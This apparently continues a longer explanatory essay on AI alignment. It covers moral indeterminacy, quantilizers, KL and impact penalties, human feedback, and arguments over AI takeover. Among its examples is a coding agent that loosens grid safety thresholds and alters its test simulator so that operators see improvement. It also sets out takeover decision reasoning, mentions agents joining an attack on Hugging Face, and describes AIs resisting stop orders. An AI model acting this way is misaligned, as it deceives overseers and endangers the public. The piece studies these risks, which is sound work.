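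If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the size of the target depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose we cap them separately, with a floor for the bad that matches the ceiling for the good, and that a utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling. If a civilisation spread across $10^{22}$ stars uses one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources for something as bad as that utopia is good, it creates one star system's worth of bad things. That is halfway to the floor, so the civilisation can't be worth more than half the ceiling. On this view the target is narrow because almost any trace of suffering, repeated across so many stars, adds up to a large loss.

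The target is wide if we subtract the bad from the good and then cap the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view implausible. If misery across a million galaxies exactly cancelled the joy elsewhere, the view implies that adding a single utopia around one star would raise the future's value from no better than extinction to mostly great. But the linear view also has a result that is hard to accept, since it ranks a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that ranking the gamble higher doesn't mean anyone should take it. Someone who finds that ranking stranger than the galaxy example could still reasonably keep the capped view.

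### Values with no exact content

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views on which any two prospects can be compared, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. People's actual values may be less exact. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams imagines someone who got drunk at a party and made a borderline promise to vote for a candidate there. The person remembers every word but still can't say whether it was a promise. Williams also describes choosing between a charity for homeless people and one for the arts, where there may be no fact about how much art is worth one fewer night of someone sleeping on the street.

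Wen observes that many people think it is permissible to kill one person to save a billion but not to save five. There is no obvious number at which the answer changes. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, gives the similar example of a human embryo growing in an artificial incubator. At some stage we give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it's hard to believe that this happens in one particular millisecond.

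*Supervaluation*, a standard way to analyse such cases, treats a vague property as a package of sharp properties called its *sharpenings*. *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* explains it this way when discussing whether one colour is redder than another. One sharpening of "permissible" might allow killing one person to save at least 1,000, and another might require at least a million. Killing one to save a billion is permissible on both, and killing one to save five is permissible on neither. Killing one to save 50,000 is permissible only on the first, so whether it is permissible has no determinate answer.

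This suggests a hopeful reply to the argument about narrow targets. If our values have no exact content, there is no exact target to miss, and many different futures may count as good enough. Whether that works depends on what we do when the sharpenings disagree. A generous rule counts an outcome as acceptable if it is acceptable on at least one sharpening, and a strict rule requires all of them. If $A_i$ is the set of outcomes that are acceptable on sharpening $i$, then

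$$A_{\text{some}} = A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n \qquad A_{\text{all}} = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

### Ten sharpenings

Suppose our values have ten sharpenings. The same 60 percent of familiar outcomes are acceptable on all ten. Each sharpening makes a different 1 percent of novel outcomes acceptable, and the ten sets are independent of one another.

| Outcomes | Acceptable on any given sharpening | On at least one | On all ten |
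|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Novel | 1% | 9.6% | $10^{-20}$ |

The figures for novel outcomes come from $1 - 0.99^{10}$ and $0.01^{10}$. Someone who looked only at familiar outcomes would have no reason to care which rule we use, or even to notice that the definition of acceptable can be made precise in more than one way.

The numbers are made up, but the pattern is realistic. Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well, based on pleasant experience, getting what one wants, and goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today all three imply that much the same things are worth pursuing, such as better health and less poverty. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this is partly because philosophers judge the accounts by how well they fit the same everyday cases. Accounts that agree on those cases can still disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the three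 could imply that a civilisation able to design new kinds of minds should pursue completely different futures.

Independence is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that some fraction of the outcomes acceptable on each sharpening belong to a common core acceptable on all ten, and that the sharpenings are independent outside it.

| Part of each sharpening's 1% in the common core | Acceptable on at least one | Acceptable on all ten |
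|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | $10^{-20}$ |
| A tenth | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Half | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Nine tenths | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Overlap affects the strict rule much more than the generous one. A common core of a tenth raises the strict share by a factor of $10^{17}$ but barely changes the generous share. The generous share must lie between 1 percent, if all ten sets are identical, and 10 percent, if none of them overlap. Even the generous rule therefore gives a share far below the 60 percent for familiar outcomes.

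A thousand independent sharpenings would remove that limit, and more than 99.99 percent of novel outcomes would be acceptable on at least one. But a typical outcome would be unacceptable on about 990 of them, so being acceptable on at least one would mean very little.

The overlap probably also depends on the standard. Most ways of making "humanity survives" precise will agree about most futures, so the strict rule rules out few extra futures there. The overlap is much smaller for "near-best". Some environmentalists might want to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, while a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might want to fill it with happy people. If our values are indeterminate between those two views, no future may be near-best on both.

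### Whether a borderline outcome is good enough

Some people see moral indeterminacy as good news. *I'm an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined* predicts that even a superintelligent oracle wouldn't bring moral experts to agree, because several options will be defensible. A reply suggests that this could make many more acts permissible than a complete ranking would. A complete ranking makes every option below the top worse than some alternative, while a ranking with gaps can leave many options that are no worse than any other.

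That is reassuring about near-best standards, but less so about a decent future, since two dreadful options can also be impossible to rank.

The generous rule also faces a logical objection, because it counts an outcome as acceptable if it is not determinately unacceptable. *Supervaluationism Without Gaps* (Roberts, 2013) describes the standard version of supervaluation before proposing an alternative. According to the standard version, it is neither true nor false that a borderline bald man is bald. Likewise, it isn't true that a borderline acceptable outcome is acceptable.

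In an example from Williams, the difference affects what you should do. You have promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and you can choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Surely you should bring the spoon, but a rule that treats borderline options as just as good as clear ones can't explain why.

If both pieces of cutlery were greenish-blue, the strict rule would forbid both. Williams thinks a theory of what to do should avoid this result, since "do neither" is useless advice to someone who has to do one or the other. An AI might also be able to do nothing, but that leads to some future too, which may be borderline. A sensible compromise is to choose outcomes that are acceptable on every sharpening when there are any, and to settle for borderline ones only when there aren't.

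Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, so in a borderline case the word either applies or doesn't, and we don't know which. If all ten sharpenings are equally likely to be correct, an outcome that passes on only one has a 10 percent chance of being acceptable. The generous rule would still count that outcome as a success, which is hard to defend when everyone's future is at stake.

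Whichever theory is right, indeterminacy doesn't make everything borderline. Gamester (2025) notes in *Expressivism and moral vagueness* that some actions are clearly impermissible even though permissibility is vague. Similarly, a man with a full head of hair is clearly not bald, even though "bald" is vague. In the example with ten independent sharpenings, 90.4 percent of novel outcomes are unacceptable on every one. An Earth without breathable air would be terrible on every sharpening of what people want. The hopeful claim therefore can't help when an AI brings about an outcome like that. At most, it helps with cases on which reasonable versions of our values disagree.

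### When other people's values are the imperfect goal

Different people's values can diverge in the same way as different ways of making one vague value precise. Carlsmith explores this in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), starting from Yudkowsky's claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leaves almost nothing worthwhile. If that is true of slightly different values in general, it should apply to other people as well as to AIs. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a future that repeats one perfect experience forever, or with lives spent in a convincing simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of worthless futures.

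Even very similar moral views can favor very different futures when the people who hold them have enough power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would support a hospital, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. Two classical utilitarians could also disagree about which experience is best to repeat, and each might regard the other's universe as mostly wasted. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares such views to train lines that share a track through the city and then branch off to opposite ends of the region.

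Carlsmith follows this reasoning to its conclusion. If small differences in values are fatal, you can trust only your present self with the future. Other people's values differ from yours, and reading a book or falling in love might permanently change your own slightly.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks that many people would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument stops applying. Humans do have similar brains, bodies and upbringings, which an AI may lack, but Carlsmith argues that nobody has shown these similarities are enough to keep most people from being disastrous rulers of the universe by one another's standards. If small differences in values are harmless between people, that is some evidence that they could be harmless in an AI, though an AI's values might differ from ours by much more.

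One possible answer is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it too. People agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal, so this agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both and has to decide what to use them for.

### Sharing the future

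People with different values live together reasonably well, partly because none of them controls everything. Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent that takes over the universe and optimizes it as hard as possible, which we would have reason to fear from almost anyone.

Suppose instead that several parties divide the universe equally and each cares only about its own share. Each party then gets a fraction of what it could have achieved alone, and that fraction depends on how much it values additional resources.

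| Parties | Value proportional to resources | Value proportional to their square root | Value that reaches its ceiling at 1% of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

A hundred parties can all have their best possible future if everyone's values level off early as resources increase. But if everyone's values are linear in resources, even ten parties can't all get a mostly great future by dividing the universe.

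Trade can improve on an equal division when people want different things. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, which would give both groups nearly everything they want. Some resources can also serve two goals at once. People who value only pleasure and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. A similar arrangement could help someone whose own values are indeterminate. If two very different ways of making those values precise each require only part of the universe, a future that is acceptable on both is more likely.

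Trade works less well between people who want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. If two religious groups each want every galaxy to worship their own god, they have little to offer each other, though either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist. Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over some resources, and the animal lover may end up worse off than if the two had never met.

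A deal also requires each side to have something the other wants, or enough strength to protect itself. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky expects AIs to be so much more powerful than people that they could make deals among themselves and leave us out. A balance of power among AIs with different goals, such as making staples or drawing pins, doesn't help people if none of the AIs has any use for us.

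A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that new agents with different values aren't generally bad for us. If they were, population growth would be bad too, yet few people would prefer an Earth of 800 million to one of 8 billion just to have a bigger share of power. The commenter added that AIs could be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. Population growth is also weak evidence about agents that could rebuild the galaxies, because it has mostly added people who choose among familiar options, where human values largely agree.

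Carlsmith asks whether, if people's values level off once they have enough, an AI's values could too. That would weaken its reason to fight for the whole universe, though it might still want control over everyone else to make sure nobody took its share.

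## Limiting the options or the optimization

An AI whose values levelled off early would gain little from extreme outcomes, but its designers may not be able to shape its values that precisely. They could instead limit how hard it searches, or which options it is willing to take. If the AI chooses only from a part of the reachable set where most outcomes are acceptable, it matters much less that the acceptable share of the whole set is tiny.

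### Choosing at random from the top few percent

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a design of this kind by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random.

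Suppose a restaurant has records of 10,000 dinners served by ordinary cooks, and a machine ranks them by how many plates came back empty. The top-ranked dinner had very small portions, and a maximizer would serve it every night. A quantilizer with $q$ set to 1 percent picks each night's dinner at random from the top 100. If the other 99 are good dinners, it serves the small portions one night in a hundred on average.

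Write $\gamma(a)$ for the base probability of an action and $Q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Discarding everything below the top fraction $q$ makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. So for any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}E_\gamma[c]$$

If the base has a one in a million chance of disaster and $q$ is 1 percent, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent, which is a reasonable fear if the highest-scoring actions tend to be extreme. The bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the disasters are. New technology could add a trillion terrible outcomes to the reachable set without changing the bound, as long as the base's own chance of disaster stayed the same.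 Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm this low.

In one of MIRI's examples, a system could lower cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. Hardly any doctor would do that, so a quantilizer based on doctors' actions would rarely do it either. An agent that accepts any plan above a certain score might build a maximizer to reach that score. A quantilizer avoids this if the people it copies would find it bizarre to hand the decision to a maximizer, but AI researchers might not find it bizarre.

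The guarantee depends on how often actions from the base distribution go wrong. If they go wrong one time in fifty, setting $q$ to 1 percent only bounds the risk at 200 percent, which is no limit at all. Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* gives the assumption behind the guarantee, which is that designers may forget some failures when they write a reward but shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators often made a mistake that their criteria for a good coolant left out. A quantilizer that copied them could have made it even more often, because the coolant scored so well.

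Taylor found that quantilizers also behave badly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a harmful scheme takes five steps, each of which a person would take one time in a hundred. A person would complete the scheme about once in 10 billion tries. But if each step is the highest-scoring option when it comes up, a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time with $q$ at 1 percent will complete the scheme every time. If the quantilizer chose a whole five-step plan at once, the chance of it choosing the scheme would be at most one in 100 million.

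*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent visits every state, then settles at random in one whose observed reward passes a threshold. If 10 states in 1,000 give false readings, the best threshold by the paper's formula is $1 - \sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.9. If 100 states pass, at least 90 of them are as good as they look. A maximizer, by contrast, might settle permanently in a false one. If only 10 states pass, all of them could be false, so there is no guarantee that any are as good as they look.

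LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry on a forum about rationality and AI, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But some of its parts exist. A language model trained on human text provides a rough base distribution. Keeping the best of $n$ answers obeys the same bound, with $n$ in place of $1/q$, because a harmful answer has at most $n$ chances to appear in $n$ draws.

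### A penalty for departing from a base policy

Marklund and colleagues, whose first theorem concerned how much information a safe objective needs, also proved a more hopeful result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts from a base policy $P_0$, which picks at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The agent then chooses new probabilities $P$ to maximize

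$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - D(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which penalizes departing from the base. The number $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimizes. The solution multiplies each policy's base probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy score}}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Cross and colleagues use the same formula as one example of an optimizer, and their catastrophes concern what happens as the equivalent of $\lambda$ grows without limit.

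Suppose about 90 percent of the base policies achieve nothing, 10 percent do something useful, and one in 10,000 ends in disaster. These outcomes have true values of 0, 1 and −10, but proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2.

| $\lambda$ | Chance of a useful result | Chance of disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.3% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 68% | 1.4% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 82% | 4.5% | 0.37 |
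| 5 | 83% | 12% | −0.40 |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | −9.5 |

Goldilocks' Law holds for any information budget above zero. Some proxy within the budget, combined with some level of $\lambda$, gives a better true result than the best policy that uses no information. The only condition is that the base policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise the agent has nothing to choose between.

The proof looks at the first small push away from the base. If $V$ is the expected true value, then

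$$\left.\frac{dV}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda = 0} = E\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{P_0}(\text{proxy value}, \text{true value})\right]$$

so a little optimization helps whenever the proxy and the true values tend to rise together across the base policies. Marklund and colleagues use a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise, which makes this covariance positive. The gain may be minute. The theorem also covers only a well-chosen proxy, and one whose errors favoured the worse base policies could do harm from the first push.

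The theorem also does not identify the best $\lambda$. The expected proxy score rises with each row of the table, so a designer cannot use it to find the best $\lambda$. If disasters were ten times rarer in the base, the best $\lambda$ would be about 4.5. A designer who used 4.5 when disasters were in fact one in 10,000 would get an expected true value of 0.08, which is worse than not optimizing.

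Developers penalize departures from the original model and sometimes stop training early. Both limits can be seen as restricting how much the agent learns about its environment.

A KL penalty guards against rare disasters less reliably than a quantilizer does. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance under the base, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 percent takes it at most one time in 10,000, even though the quantilizer's divergence can be about 4.6. Raising that action's probability to 1 percent adds only about 0.08 to the divergence, so an agent under a KL penalty can stay close to its base on average while making one terrible action far more likely. This helps explain why Kwa and colleagues found that the penalty can fail when very large errors in the reward are common enough. They found the same weakness when the penalty compares how often the agent ends up in each state.

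### Penalties on impact

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how unusual an agent's behaviour is, but ordinary actions can still have enormous effects, and these methods can discourage unusual actions that would have hardly any. An *impact penalty* limits the effects themselves by lowering the agent's score according to how much it changes the world, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

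A penalty for each kilogram moved would stop the sorcerer's apprentice from flooding the workshop. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 10 points and the agent loses 0.01 points per kilogram. Carrying four buckets, which hold about 40 kilograms, scores about 9.6. Flooding the room with five tonnes of water raises the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, which adds 0.009 points, but it incurs a penalty of 50 points.

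It is hard to decide which changes to penalize. If the penalty covers only what the agent itself moves, the agent can avoid it by using helpers, as before. If it covers every physical difference, it includes the air currents from each footstep, which might change the weather a month later. Penalizing only the changes people care about requires the information about human values that the designer was already short of.

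An impact penalty that ignores whether changes are good also discourages good ones. An agent that discovered a vaccine would be penalized for the millions of lives it saved. It might even prefer that patients tell nobody about the vaccine, since the spread of that news would also count as impact.

MIRI mentions a narrower idea, "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only in a chosen domain. For example, a hospital's AI might be free to change treatments but not to affect the electricity supply. Such a limit is much easier to specify than low impact on everything, but it protects only the domains that someone thought to list.

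### Feedback while the agent acts

People could also keep correcting an agent as it works. In the earlier example of a million boxes, the designer had to specify in advance what was good in every box, including those that would never open. Someone who could wait until a box opened would need to provide only about 4 bits for that box, instead of 4 million bits for all of them. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on continuing feedback, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

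Their example of a power grid suggests how it might fail. A coding agent maintains the grid's software and is rewarded for fewer outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Operators who watch only the outage count and the test results will see an improvement and approve of it. An engineer who noticed the change could patch the reward, but a serious blackout might come first.

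More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If five engineers each independently miss a bad change 1 percent of the time, all five will miss it once in 10 billion times. But if they all rely on the altered simulator, they will probably all miss it.

Refusing an option that people can't judge is the safest response, but it gives up whatever good the option would have done. Approving it because nothing looks wrong may teach the agent that hidden damage earns approval. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith hopes that other AI systems could help people evaluate such work, so that people can keep training an agent on the tasks it is actually doing. Those systems would need to be trustworthy on the same hard questions.

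People may also have time to review only a small sample of an agent's work. If they check a random 1 percent, and the agent can't tell which, they have a 99 percent chance of catching an agent that misbehaves 500 times but only a 1 percent chance of catching one that misbehaves once. Such checks therefore offer little protection if a single act can do serious harm.

In some designs, an agent accepts correction because it is unsure what people want. Carlsmith points out that such an agent has a reason to resolve its uncertainty in ways people would hate, such as scanning their brains. It might also stop accepting correction once it became confident.

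### Whether an AI with alien motives could be safe

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could make a superintelligence accept limits at all. Carlsmith reconstructs the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as follows.

1. Current training methods will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour.
2. The world that best satisfies those drives will be one that people would find worthless.
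3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over and create that world.

If all three are true, building a superintelligence with current methods leaves no place for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who had more children but gave them a taste for sex. When people invented contraception, they kept the pleasure and had fewer children. New technology could reveal a similar mismatch in an AI that had seemed well-behaved. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that current methods aren't good enough to produce even a near miss, such as an AI that cares about everything we do except music and freedom. He expects goals that look roughly right in training but are maximized by something very different.

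The argument also depends on the AI wanting more than it has. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing fully satisfies, so more matter and energy would always help a little. If an AI had 100 independent drives, each with a 5 percent chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one insatiable drive would be 99.4 percent.

Carlsmith replies that such a drive gives the AI some reason to take over, but other motives could outweigh it. In the earlier comparison, an AI attempted a takeover when its chance of success $p$ exceeded the value $h$ it placed on a world run by people. If it also objects to what a takeover would involve, and that objection has strength $c$, it makes the attempt only when

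$$p - c > h$$

Even an AI that puts $h$ at 0.01 and is certain to succeed will hold back if $c$ is at least 0.99.

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that a world optimized hard for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject "rogue" options, such as deceiving their overseers or resisting shutdown. An AI might do this reliably for reasons people would find strange. Suppose it cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI is still safe if the two concepts agree about the dangerous options it meets.

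He compares rejecting dishonest actions to sorting photographs of cats, and seeking the best possible universe to producing the most cat-like image possible. He thinks sorting demands less accuracy. An AI that rejects dishonest actions won't lie today even if its honesty leads it to lie five times tomorrow. Since it isn't trying to minimize lying in the world, its honesty gives it no reason to seize power.

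Yudkowsky has argued that very capable agents will tend to maximize one consistent goal, because an agent that doesn't may accept a series of trades that leaves it poorer. Carlsmith answers that an agent can rank its options consistently at every moment while always refusing to lie. Any resulting losses might also be too small to create much pressure to change.

The best answer to Carlsmith is that planning turns sorting back into a search. An AI told to make money over ten years will look for the most profitable plans that it doesn't reject as dishonest. If it rejects 99.99 percent of dangerous plans and considers a million of them, about 100 will pass. Giving honesty more weight doesn't change which plans count as dishonest, and it can make the AI useless. If the AI loses 1,000 points for a lie and each email has a one in 1,000 chance of counting as a lie, it loses a point per email on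 average and may stop writing emails.

Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. His most promising response is that the goal and the restraint needn't be separate. If an AI pursues profit only because its instructions say to, then misunderstanding those instructions in some strange situation might also weaken its pursuit of profit. The AI could then stop being useful instead of becoming dangerous. A commenter doubted that training would produce this arrangement, arguing that training for results would lead an AI to treat an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing the task. On this view, the AI's honesty would be only an outer layer around the part that plans. Current evidence doesn't settle which of them is right. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values are disastrous, but no comparable argument about slight flaws in how an AI rejects rogue options.

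Carlsmith's case is strongest when an AI has few dangerous options. If it has ten independent routes to power and rejects each with 99 percent reliability, it will reject all ten about 90 percent of the time. With 1,000 routes, the chance falls to 0.004 percent. He mainly has in mind AIs of intermediate capability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work could help make later systems safer. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to restrain AIs that are smarter than humans.

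He also hopes that if a few copies of an AI go rogue, the vast majority will help to deal with them. More than half of the agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although the model behaved much better in some later tests with ChatGPT's instructions and software. So agents can learn to reject such options, but whether they do may depend heavily on their surroundings.

### The good outcomes that limits exclude

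The quantilizer's bound applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a person acting from the base has a one in a trillion chance of finding a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 percent has at most a one in 10 billion chance. Setting $q$ to one in a trillion would allow the cure, but if the base has a one in a million chance of disaster, the bound on harm would be meaningless. To make a result likely without making disaster likely, $q$ has to be no larger than the base's chance of the result and far larger than its chance of disaster. A quantilizer is therefore useful only for results that people acting from the base would reach much more often than they would cause a catastrophe.

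The other limits have similar drawbacks. A KL penalty discourages an agent from departing from familiar behaviour, an impact penalty discourages it from producing large benefits, and human feedback tends to keep it to options that people can judge. People want very capable AI largely for cures and inventions they couldn't find themselves, and Marklund and colleagues say that how to reduce the risk without giving up such capabilities is an open problem.

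Carlsmith's approach would exclude the fewest options. An AI that refused only to deceive people or seize power could still invent drugs nobody had imagined, and would lose only the gains that required forbidden means, such as profits from breaking the law. But the approach offers no numerical guarantee, and it depends on the AI recognising dangerous options that people may never have classified.

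People could also expand the limits gradually by checking which of a quantilizer's new actions turned out well, adding those to the base, and quantilizing again. Safety would depend mostly on the checks. Without them, three rounds with $q$ at 1 percent can multiply the original risk by a million, enough to turn a one in a million chance of disaster into a certainty.
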